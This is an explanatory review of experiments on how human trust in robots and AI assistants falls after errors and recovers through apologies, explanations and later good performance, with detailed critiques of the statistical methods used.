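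Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes regression to the mean if both groups start at the same level, but a group that starts lower by chance will rise more. *What Is the Numerical Nature of Pain Relief?* (2021) raises this objection to comparing plain changes in clinical trials. In the drone study, the group without an apology was lower at T2, so regression to the mean may have raised it slightly more, and the true repair effect may be somewhat larger than 0.46.

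The usual remedy is to adjust for the starting rating, with a method called analysis of covariance:

adjusted repair effect = gap at T3 − b × gap at T2

Researchers estimate b from the data. It is how many points higher trust tends to be at T3 for each extra point at T2. If b is 0, the formula compares final trust levels and gives 0.74 for the drone study. If b is 1, it compares changes in trust and gives about 0.45, which differs from the earlier 0.46 only because of rounding. An illustrative value of 0.5 would give about 0.60.

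Adjustment also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of participants. If T2 and T3 have equal variance and correlation r, Wan's formulas give the following variances for the estimated repair effect, relative to a comparison of final levels. A lower variance means a more precise estimate.

| Comparison | Formula | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final levels | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
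| Changes | 2 × (1 − r) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Adjusted final levels | 1 − r² | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

If the T2 and T3 ratings have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for the T2 rating gives the same precision with about a quarter fewer people. When the correlation is low, comparing changes is worse than ignoring the T2 rating, because the subtraction adds the random error in T2 to the random error in T3.

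### A robot that refused to help

*When Robots Say No*, published in October 2025, shows how these choices affect a study's conclusions. Its 38 participants played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to come when the player needed it. It told 19 players "I'm busy" and the other 19 that it couldn't come right now because it had to help someone evacuate first. It returned after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

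In the game, players rated their trust in the robot nine times on a scale from 1 to 10. The fourth rating came before the refusal, the fifth just after it, and the ninth at the end.

| Measure | Refusal only | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (fourth rating) | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| T2 (fifth rating) | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| T3 (ninth rating) | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Points regained | 1.95 | 3.15 |
| Remaining deficit | 1.90 | 0.06 |
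| Share regained | 51% | 98% |

Every measure favours the explanation. The groups' rises from T2 to T3 differ by 1.20 points, but that formula doesn't suit this study. The robot gave its explanation during the refusal, so players had already read it when they gave the fifth rating. T2 therefore includes any immediate benefit, and subtracting T2 removes that benefit from the result.

T1 is the last rating unaffected by the explanation. From T1 to the final rating, trust fell by 0.06 points with the explanation and by 1.90 without it, a difference of 1.84. The final trust levels differ by 1.68 points. Both 1.84 and 1.68 are better estimates of the explanation's total effect than 1.20.

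Two features of the design limit what the estimate means. No group played without a refusal, so the study can't show whether trust would have kept rising above 8. Also, the short message, "I'm busy", is a rude reply to someone in a burning building, so some of the difference may come from that rudeness rather than from the reason in the long message. A group that got a refusal as polite as the long one, but without a reason, would have helped separate the two effects.

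### Was the recovery statistically significant?

The paper's most useful test compares the two groups' final ratings directly. This Mann-Whitney test ranks all the ratings together and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher (U = 105, p = .026). Across the 361 pairs with one player from each group, the player who got the explanation gave the higher final rating in about 71%, counting ties as half. This is reasonable evidence that the explanation helped, though the study was small.

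The researchers also used the Mann-Whitney test to compare ratings from before and after the refusal within each group. This was a mistake, because the test is for independent samples and both sets of ratings came from the same 19 people. Someone who rates generously before the refusal probably does so afterward too. A paired test, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, accounts for this by using each person's own change.

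The two approaches assume different amounts of random variation in the average change. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings and r is their correlation, the variation is proportional to:

- Separate people: s₁² + s₂²
- The same people: s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is half as large. Using the wrong test therefore usually makes a real change harder to detect.

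This matters most for the longer trust questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.35 points with the refusal alone (p = .047) and by 5.79 points with the explanation (p = .090). The researchers take the second result as a sign that the explanation helped trust recover, because that fall wasn't significant. But the two falls differ by only 0.56 points on a 100-point scale. If people's scores before and after were even moderately correlated, a paired test would probably have found both falls significant.

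The questionnaire therefore offers almost no support for the explanation, while the ratings during the game offer a fair amount. This may be because players first completed the questionnaire before meeting the robot. The questionnaire compares players' final trust with their initial expectations, whereas the ratings during the game compare final trust with the trust the robot had earned by the fourth rating.

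### "Significant in one group but not in the other"

The paper makes a similar argument from the ratings during the game. Between the fourth and ninth ratings, trust fell significantly after the refusal alone (p = .0089) but not after the refusal with an explanation (p = .86). Neither test compares the groups with each other, so these results don't establish that the explanation made the difference.

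Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups*, show how often this reasoning fails. They simulated 10,000 trials, each with two groups of 30 people who improved by the same amount on average. Each group had a 75% chance of showing a significant improvement. In 37.1% of the trials, one group's improvement was significant and the other's wasn't. Comparing the two groups directly produced a false difference in only about 5%.

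The reason is simple arithmetic. If each group has a chance P of a significant result, the chance that exactly one of them gets it is:

P × (1 − P) + (1 − P) × P = 2 × P × (1 − P)

For P = 0.75, this probability is 37.5%. It reaches 50% when P = 0.5, so the pattern can occur half the time even when the two treatments are equally effective.

A non-significant fall is also weak evidence that trust has fully recovered, since a small study can easily miss a real deficit. The direct comparison of final ratings is the stronger evidence in *When Robots Say No*, although its p-value is larger (.026). Adjusting that comparison for each player's fourth rating would have improved it.

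The same problem affects the drone study's conclusion about soldiers. Kox and colleagues correctly compared people who heard an apology with people who didn't, and found that it significantly increased recovery among civilians (p = .027) but not among military personnel (p = .17). They suggest that the two populations differ because saying "I am sorry" is unusual in the military. That may be true, and some of the soldiers told them so. But they analysed the two samples separately, and the p-values could easily differ this much even if the apology worked equally well on both. To show that soldiers respond differently, they would need to compare the size of the repair effect directly between the two samples.

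## Do apologies and explanations repair trust after an error?

On average, apologies and explanations restore a little of the trust lost after an error. They seem to work better after a mistake than after a choice the user dislikes. The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, which pools 22 experiments on robots with 3,763 participants. It compares each repair with no repair, so the result excludes trust that would have recovered anyway.

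Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that robots' attempts to repair trust had a statistically significant but small effect, and that apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and said researchers needed to change direction.

That conclusion may not hold for every kind of repair, because a small average can mean that all repairs help slightly, or that some help a lot while others do nothing or make things worse. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI doctors, the AI gave questionable advice and then blamed either itself, for finding inaccurate information, or the user, for not giving it enough. Overall, trust was 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI blamed itself. But the difference was 0.48 points when the AI was a plain chat window and close to zero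 (−0.05) when it looked like a human doctor. If these results had come from two separate studies, a meta-analysis would have averaged them into a small benefit that neither study found.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

The type of failure is one likely source of such differences. A failure of competence suggests that someone can't do the job, while a failure of integrity suggests that they don't hold to acceptable principles. In 2004, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues tested how the two affect trust repair between people. Their participants judged a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules, but a denial worked better when the applicant was accused of breaking them on purpose.

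The usual explanation is that people infer more from an act of cheating than from a mistake. Capable people sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, and admitting it does little further damage to trust. An apology for cheating confirms that the person cheated, which is strong evidence of dishonesty because honest people rarely cheat.

The pattern is less clear for machines. Some robot studies have also found that apologies repair trust better after failures of ability and denials after failures of integrity, but others have found the opposite. Many of these studies had robots act selfishly or break promises, which is less realistic than a robot that does what its designers intended and puts a goal ahead of the user's safety or wishes.

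### One explosion, two explanations

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested that case. (Kox also led the drone study.) In a computer game, 44 students went on two scouting missions behind a partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half of them and a human soldier for the other half. It first steered them safely past an explosive. After its next instruction, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, startling the participants but doing no harm.

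The partner then gave one of two explanations. On one mission, it said it had failed to advise the participant correctly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger.

Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 on three qualities that Mayer and colleagues had identified as grounds for trust: ability (having the skills for the task), benevolence (caring about the other person's interests), and integrity (following principles that the other person accepts).

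| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner explained an error, ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all rose, and the last two returned almost to where they had started. After it explained a choice, only ability rose, while integrity stayed about the same and benevolence fell further. The pattern was much the same for the robot and the human, although 22 people in each group may be too few to detect a modest difference.

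Kox and colleagues had expected that admitting to a weak sensor would do little to improve how capable the partner seemed. Some participants seem to have judged the partner separately from its equipment. One wrote that the human partner had trusted his device and acted on the information it gave him.

Every participant heard an explanation, so the experiment can't show that explanations caused the rise in ability ratings. Those ratings rose by similar amounts in both cases and might have risen anyway as people walked on without another explosion. The evidence that explanations affected benevolence ratings is much stronger, because the same people rated benevolence 0.7 points higher after one explanation and 0.5 points lower after the other. The passage of time can't account for both changes.

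However, the explanations differed in more than the cause they gave. The partner with the weak sensor said "I failed", which Kox and colleagues suggest may have worked as an apology, while the partner that chose the fast route admitted no fault. A third version, in which the partner said it had been wrong to put speed first, would show how much of the difference came from accepting blame.

### When the violation is a disagreement over values

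Kox and colleagues define benevolence partly as how well a partner's intentions and priorities seem to match one's own, which is close to perceived alignment. Their result suggests that when an AI explains a choice the user dislikes, perceived alignment can fall further even as the AI seems more capable.

This makes sense because the explanation gave participants new information. After the explosion, they could only guess why it had happened. Once they heard that the partner had put speed ahead of their safety, they had good reason to disagree with the item stating that it "would act in my best interest". The lower rating was arguably more accurate than the earlier one, even though participants' own orders had been to search the area both thoroughly and quickly.

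The lecturer whose assistant refused a student's extension is in a similar position. If the assistant explains that it followed the lecturer's usual rules, the lecturer learns that it did what it set out to do and would probably do it again. An apology for the inconvenience wouldn't change that. The lecturer needs to know that the assistant will weigh an emergency differently next time, which requires changing its priorities or adding a rule that it must ask first.

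Trust in the partner that explained its choice averaged 2.9 across the three qualities both before and after the explanation, even though perceived ability had risen and perceived benevolence had fallen. A researcher who saw only that average might conclude that the explanation had no effect.

### Saying sorry and saying that something has changed

If people mainly want to know whether a failure will happen again, saying that the AI has changed should help more than expressing regret. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) supports this, though only for mistakes. In its experiment, 300 people judged an AI's labels for pictures. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, so participants could easily spot mistakes. Others showed invented shapes or obscure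 animals, so participants had to decide whether to believe the AI.

The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each block of ten. Before the last block, one group got no message. The other groups each read that the AI was sorry, that it wasn't to blame, that it promised to do better, or that its underlying model had been updated.

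The table shows how much higher or lower final trust was with each message than with none, after adjusting for earlier ratings. The first row comes directly from the paper, and the others follow from the differences it reports between messages.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

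The errors had lowered trust by about 0.7 points, and the benefit of the update message was about as large. Pareek and colleagues rank the apology second, but its only significant advantage was over the denial. Only 30 people per task read each message, too few to reliably detect a benefit of 0.3 points. A small benefit from the apology is still plausible because the estimate is similar in both tasks, and it would fit the meta-analysis.

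The promise had almost no effect on trust, although it was also about the future. Some participants doubted that an AI could make promises. An update is a more believable reason for a machine to improve, and the researchers added a six-second pause to make the update look real.

The AI had not been updated. The researchers had scheduled better answers for everyone, so the message's claim of an update appeared to be true. People who read the message had a reason to expect the improvement to last, while people who read nothing saw the AI get better for no apparent reason. The message might have done harm if the mistakes had continued.

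Other experiments also combine apologies or explanations with better performance. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times, and they rated it higher when it acknowledged its failures and apologised than when it stayed silent. But when the robot identified exactly what had gone wrong, it also started correcting the misplaced piece or failed grasp, so the apology alone may not explain the higher ratings.

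### Recovery through good performance alone

An AI can regain people's cooperation without any repair. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 280 people screen X-ray images of baggage for weapons and tools with an AI's help. The AI gave 12 correct results, then three wrong ones, then 24 correct ones. It never apologised or mentioned its mistakes. Some participants saw explanations of its results throughout, either as a highlighted area of the image or as similar objects from its training, and others saw none.

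Participants agreed with the AI much less often during the three errors, and about as often afterwards as before. Agreement followed this path whether or not people saw explanations. (The test for a difference gave p = .20.)

Agreement is a poor measure of trust here, so its full recovery doesn't show that trust recovered. The researchers had chosen errors that were easy to see, and people in a pilot study found the forbidden items 91% of the time without any AI. Someone with no trust in the AI could have inspected each bag, rejected the three wrong results and accepted most of the right ones, and their agreement would have fallen and recovered in the same way.

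Participants also completed a trust questionnaire before and after the task, and on most questions they trusted the AI more afterwards. Nobody completed the questionnaire just after the errors, so it can't show how far trust fell. Participants may have trusted the AI more because it was more accurate than they had been told to expect. They were told 84.7%, and it got 36 of 39 bags right, or 92%.

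*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) measured trust just after an error. In the second study, 294 South Korean adults with investing experience went through three rounds of hypothetical financial advice, some from an AI and some from a human expert. One group got good advice throughout. The other two got bad advice in the second round and learned that the recommended fund had lost money. One of these two groups then read an explanation covering a fall in biotech shares, global interest rates and the risk of concentrating investments.

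| Group | Trust after Round 1 (1–7) | Trust after Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error without explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |
| Error with explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |

All three groups ended with more trust than they had at the start. Han and Ko describe recovery as "partial" in some places and as going beyond the baseline in others. Both descriptions are defensible, because people who saw an error finished above their own starting level but slightly below people who saw none.

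The paper concludes that explanations significantly helped trust recover (p < .001), but the averages give little support for a lasting benefit. From the first round to the last, trust rose by only 0.07 points more with an explanation than without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The significant result comes from a test of whether the two groups' ratings changed differently over the three rounds. Since the groups started and finished almost level, their ratings must have differed mainly in the second round.

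How to interpret this result depends on when participants read the explanation. The procedure suggests that they read it after giving their second-round ratings, so it couldn't have affected those ratings. If they read it before rating, it reduced the fall in trust, which would be useful but isn't the same as speeding up recovery. Either way, participants who read no explanation had caught up by the end, after one more round of good advice.

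### Why the studies reach different answers

The AI doctors did much worse, regaining only about a third of the trust they had lost. Chen and colleagues tested eight responses to the bad advice, and even the best left trust about a point below its starting level. Differences in how the four studies were designed explain much of the contrast.

| Study | What went wrong | What happened before the final rating | Group without repair? | Final trust compared with the start |
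|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareek and colleagues | 8 of 10 labels were wrong | Ten trials at 80% accuracy | Yes | Higher after the update message, only partly recovered without a message |
| Wang and colleagues | Three results in a row were wrong | 24 correct results | Yes, a group without explanations | Higher on most questions |
| Han and Ko | One fund lost money | One round of good advice | Yes | Higher in every group |
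| Chen and colleagues | Advice contradicted what people knew | Only the AI's response | No | Lower in every group |

The clearest difference between the studies is how much good work people saw from the AI between the error and the final rating. Chen's participants rated the AI right after reading its response, so they could judge only what it said. In the other studies, the AI first went back to giving mostly good answers, and trust recovered further. A final rating taken straight after an apology measures the apology's effect, but after 24 correct results it mostly measures the effect of those results, and any effect of the apology may have faded or been outweighed.

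The studies with an untreated group also suggest more modest benefits from apologies and explanations. In Han and Ko's experiment, trust eventually recovered just as well without an explanation, and in Pareek's, an apology wasn't clearly better than silence. All of Chen's participants got some response, so that experiment can only compare responses with each other. A reply that expressed sympathy left trust 0.22 points higher than one that gave advice on dosage. Part of that difference may come from the questionnaire, because one of its three items asked whether AI doctors are willing to look after patients' health interests, and a warm reply is directly relevant to that.

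The severity of an error explains less of the drop in trust than one might expect. Trust fell by about 0.7 points when Pareek's AI got eight out of ten labels wrong, and by 2.16 points after a single conversation about fish oil in Chen's study. Both studies used seven-point scales, but with different questions. People may care more about one piece of doubtful medical advice than about a series of mislabelled shapes, which had no consequences for anyone. Chen's participants had also never seen their AI do well.

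An error that is serious in a study's scenario may also matter less to the participant. At a real airport, missing a weapon is much worse than raising a false alarm. Yet Wang's participants agreed with the AI slightly more often after it had missed items than after it had raised false alarms (an odds ratio of 1.21, p = .045). This may be because no one was in danger and each bag was worth the same 15-cent bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the visual explanation, which came only with false alarms, may also have made people warier by showing them how the AI had gone wrong.

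All four studies concern errors of competence. The AI mislabelled a picture, misread an X-ray, picked a losing fund or gave doubtful medical advice, and afterwards it could show or claim that it would do better. Good performance is a natural remedy for such errors, but after a disagreement over values it could make matters worse, because the AI would be pursuing the wrong priority efficiently.

### The apology people prefer

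Some studies ask which apology people prefer rather than whether they trust the AI afterwards. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user called Alice. It got the time of a booking wrong, invented a reference to a research paper, or suggested nursing or teaching to her, after which she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. Participants chose between pairs of apologies, which either said only "I'm sorry", explained the cause of the mistake, or expressed concern about its effects.

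People preferred the explanation overall, most clearly for the booking. For the invented reference, they had no clear favorite. For the biased career advice, they preferred the apology that acknowledged the harm, and the explanation did no better than a bare "I'm sorry" (p = .33). The chatbot had explained that its assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse.

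This fits Kox and colleagues' findings. In both studies, an explanation worked well after a mistake but poorly when the failure raised a question of values. The agreement is loose because 40% of the reactions to the biased advice described it as a minor error, and one participant thought Alice was being too sensitive.

Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether people would trust a chatbot to be right next time if it made each of three mistakes, but they didn't measure trust after each apology. People were more willing to trust the chatbot after the wrong booking time than after the other two mistakes. Each apology also came with a successful correction, and Alice always thanked the chatbot, so participants never saw an apology fail or a correction without an apology.

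A person can prefer an apology and still trust the AI less because of it. The chatbot's explanation for the invented reference was that it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them. Someone might well choose that apology for its honesty and then look up every reference the chatbot gives. In about 7% of the cases where participants rejected an explanatory apology, they said the explanation had made the chatbot less credible.

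## How does the length of a session change the result?

A longer study usually finds more recovery, because participants see more good work from the AI between its error and their last rating. But length can mean the minutes a participant spends, the number of trials, the number of trials after the error, or the number of days the sessions span, and a study can be long by one of these measures and short by another.

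*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) ran 50 trials in about nine minutes. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) ran 14 trials in about 14 minutes. *Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) spread seven trials over seven days. The 2023 experiment with a warehouse robot and 400 participants ran ten trials, with three errors, in 15 to 25 minutes.

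| Study | Time | Trials | Trials after the last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Steyvers | About 9 minutes | 50 | None set aside, as the AI was wrong half the time |
| Freel and colleagues | About 14 minutes | 14 | 0 to 13 |
| Warehouse robot | 15 to 25 minutes | 10 | 1 |
| Zafari and colleagues | 7 days | 7 | 3 |

The number of trials before an error limits how much people can learn about the AI, and so how much trust they have to lose. The number of trials after the error limits how much recovery a study can detect. A session's duration in minutes matters mainly because participants lose attention over time. Only sessions on separate days can show what happens when people have time to forget an error or a chance to stop using the AI.

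### Recovery that slows down

*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) is a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The 68 participants saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. For each answer, they rated how reliable it was and how much they trusted the model overall.

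Trust dropped right after the error and then rose along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Ratings of reliability recovered much faster. This is expected because participants rated the reliability of each new answer, but rated their trust in a model that had already made a mistake.

An invented curve shows what this shape means for the length of a study. Suppose that after n trials people have regained this many points of trust:

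regained trust = 0.5 × ln(n)

After 3 trials, participants have regained 0.55 points of trust. After 17 trials, the number that followed the error in the trivia study, they have regained 1.42. If the error lowered their trust by 2 points, they need about 55 trials to regain them all. Doubling the number of trials adds 0.35 points, so going from 17 trials to 34 adds only as much as going from one to two.

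The measured slope of recovery therefore depends on when the researchers end the session. Between the first and third trials, trust on this curve rises by about 0.27 points per trial. Someone who extended that line would expect trust to regain the full 2 points by the ninth trial.

Seventeen trials also can't show whether trust will ever return. Compare the logarithmic curve with one that levels off for good at 1.5 points, 1.5 × (1 − e^(−(n − 1) ÷ 5)):

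| Trials after the error | Points regained, logarithmic curve | Points regained, levelling curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 17 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| 34 | 1.76 | 1.50 |
| 55 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Over the first 17 trials, the two curves differ by at most about 0.1 points, and an average from 68 people could easily be off by that much. Yet one curve leads to full recovery and the other to a permanent loss of half a point.

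Martell and colleagues warn that early errors "may irrevocably damage" people's ability to judge how far to trust a system. Some participants expressed lasting distrust in their comments, but a logarithmic curve is still rising at the last trial, which doesn't fit well with "irrevocably". All participants also saw the error at the same point, after only two other answers, so the experiment can't show whether an early error does more damage than a late one.

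### Three strategies and no difference

Each participant in the trivia study got one of three aids meant to restore trust: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Trust recovered in the same way with all three. There was no untreated group, so the aids may all have helped, or the later correct answers alone may have restored trust.

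Nor does the result establish that the three are equally good. Sixty-eight people make about 23 per group. The margin of error for the difference between two such groups, in standard deviations, is roughly:

2 × √(2 ÷ 23) ≈ 0.6

Even if two groups of 23 people gave the same average rating, the true difference between them could be as large as 0.6 standard deviations in either direction. On a seven-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, that is about 0.7 points. The most effective repair in Pareek and colleagues' experiment, a message about a model update, had an effect of about that size. If one aid really were better than another by half a standard deviation, a comparison between groups this small would detect the difference less than 40% of the time.

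Twenty ratings per person make each person's curve more precise, but only adding more people averages out differences in how quickly they forgive. A study that compares simple averages would need about 190 people per group to reduce the margin of error to 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers who want to claim that two repairs are equivalent should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole margin of error around their estimate falls within that limit.

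### An error at the start or at the end

Freel and colleagues varied when an AI made a mistake. Their 364 participants played either a military operator or a moderator protecting children on social media, while the AI labelled 14 images. After each image, participants said whether they agreed with the label and then learned the right answer. The AI either made no mistakes or made one, flagging something harmless as dangerous on the first image, the last image or a random one. In an earlier survey, 117 people had judged which mistakes were severe and which were minor.

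Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image, on a five-point scale.

| Severity | Error first | Error last | Error at random | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A minor error made almost no difference wherever it came, but a severe one did the most damage when it came last. Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. But people who saw the error first went on to see 13 correct labels before they rated anything, while people who saw it last saw none. On the invented curve, 13 trials would restore 1.28 points, so two errors that did the same damage at the time would produce final ratings that far apart.

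To separate the damage to trust from the recovery, researchers would have to collect one rating right after the error and another after a fixed number of correct trials. For example, participants who saw an error on image 4 and those who saw one on image 10 could each give a second rating four images later, so both groups would have the same chance to recover.

The evidence that timing matters is also weaker than the averages suggest. For the military role, Freel and colleagues list five comparisons in which a severe error at the end led to significantly lower trust, but in all five the other group had seen a minor error or none. The list doesn't include the comparison that isolates timing, which is between a severe error at the end and one at the start. The difference between those two groups is 0.26 points, which I estimate from the published averages, assuming equal group sizes, to have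 a p-value of about .06 before correction for multiple comparisons.

The people who saw no error provide a rough check on how much of this could be chance. The researchers had also assigned them to a "severe" or "minor" group, but with no error to vary, the two groups' averages should have been about the same. They differed by 0.14 points, more than half the apparent effect of timing.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that late errors do less harm than early ones because people have had time to build up trust. Their 208 participants judged 14 legal cases, each before and after an AI gave its advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and quickly recovered from both, but reliance on the advice fell only after early errors.

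The two results can both be right. An AI with a good record may lose less trust when it fails, but still end the session less trusted because there is no time left to recover. Like Freel's experiment, one described by the Berlin University Alliance found that people rated the AI as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one. The Berlin experiment found no difference in how closely people followed the AI's advice.

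### What people learn in 50 trials

Li and Steyvers asked whether people can learn to correct for an AI that misstates its own confidence. Each of their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. The AI then said which colour had the most dots and stated its confidence, and the participant judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only clue. Participants learned straight away whether their judgement was correct.

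| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

A researcher who stopped after ten trials would have concluded that people can barely tell when an overconfident AI is wrong. A few minutes later, after 50 trials, the same people could tell about as well as with an AI that reported its confidence accurately.

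The average for the reversed version combines participants who caught on to the reversal with participants who didn't. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in this version still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. Some of that 44% might have caught on with more trials, but many had stopped using the confidence score at all.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person translates the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate that it is right:

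log-odds of the person's estimate = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much attention they pay to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the person's surprise. This surprise is 1 minus their estimate if the AI was right, and 0 minus their estimate if it was wrong.

According to the model, people started with average values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. When the AI stated 90% confidence, a person with these values would put its chance of being right at 89%. If the AI was then wrong, the surprise would be −0.89. With an invented learning rate of 0.2 for both values, b would fall to 0.42 and w to 0.30, and the next time the AI stated 90%, the person would put its chance of being right at only 75%. If the AI had been right the first time, the surprise would have been just 0.11, and the person's views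 would hardly have changed.

This may help explain why trust falls fast and recovers slowly. People who trust an AI expect it to be right, so they learn a lot from an error and very little from a success. It also fits the shape of the recovery in the trivia study, since each success is less surprising than the one before. However, Li and Steyvers modelled predictions about single answers, and trust includes more than those predictions.

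People learn from more trials only if they find out how each one turned out. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. The researchers expected people's trust to match the AI's performance more closely as they gained experience, but it didn't. Participants weren't told the true diagnoses, so they had little way to discover which assessments were wrong. Fifteen cases is also far fewer than 50, and skin lesions are harder to judge than a confidence score.

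Trust can keep rising when nothing goes wrong. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with an AI's advice, and their reported trust in an accurate AI increased over the task. Measuring lost trust against an early rating would therefore understate the lasting effect of an error.

### Three errors in ten boxes

Many experiments contain a single violation, but a real assistant will fail more than once. In the warehouse experiment, the robot made errors on trials 3, 6 and 9 and repeated the same apology, promise or denial after each one. Participants rated their trust before and after every error.

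Repeated errors change what a promise means. After its first error, the robot promised to pick the right box next time, and it then picked correctly twice. Later it picked another wrong box and made the same promise. An experiment with one error would have ended before participants saw the robot break its promise.

An apology may also become less effective when it is repeated. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, argues that people who keep seeing the same prompt to think carefully learn to respond without thinking, much as they dismiss repeated computer warnings. They could react the same way to a third identical apology.

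With only ten boxes in a session, the robot had little chance to restore trust through good work. Only two correct boxes separated one error from the next, and only one followed the last error. The experiment reasonably tested the immediate effect of a repair, several times over, but it provides much less evidence about what a long run of correct boxes would have done, with or without an apology. Its main finding was that the effects of apologies and denials depended on how much of a mind people saw in the robot.

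### A week with a reading assistant

Zafari and colleagues gave 171 people a text about technology and a five-question quiz on each of seven days. An assistant called PLANT recommended which parts of the text to study. The researchers wrote the recommendations, but participants believed that software did. For about half the participants, the recommendation on day 4 was faulty. Some of these people then received a notice that one of the system's language models had malfunctioned and the problem was solved, while the others received no explanation.

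Participants rated their trust after each quiz, on a scale up to 100.

| Group | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty on day 4, with explanation | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Faulty on day 4, no explanation | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Never faulty, with explanation | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| Never faulty, no explanation | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |

One day later, people who got the explanation had regained all the trust they had lost, while those who didn't had regained 44%. Zafari and colleagues still report that their hypothesis about explanations failed, because trust on day 5 didn't differ significantly between the two groups (p = .19).

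That seems too harsh on their own result. The hypothesis was that trust would increase more with an explanation, and the test of that was significant (p < .05). Trust rose 11.4 points from day 4 to day 5 with the explanation and 3.9 points without it. Some of the difference may be chance, since trust had fallen slightly lower in the group with the explanation. Some may also come from the claim that the problem was solved, which is more like the successful update message in Pareek and colleagues' experiment than an explanation.

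In the groups that never saw a fault, average ratings moved by less than 1.5 points between day 3 and day 5, so habit or boredom can't explain the fall and rise in the other groups. But ratings in the groups that saw no fault did change significantly over the whole week.

### Three sessions and six searches

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) studied 201 people over three sessions in one week. In each session, participants searched a housing website twice for the one home out of 12 that met every requirement. They could search by hand or ask an intelligent system, which gave good or bad advice depending on the group and the session. They rated their trust in the system at the end of each session.

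First impressions strongly influenced trust, but trust recovered, and even improved, when accurate sessions followed a faulty first one. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that trust develops slowly, over several sessions.

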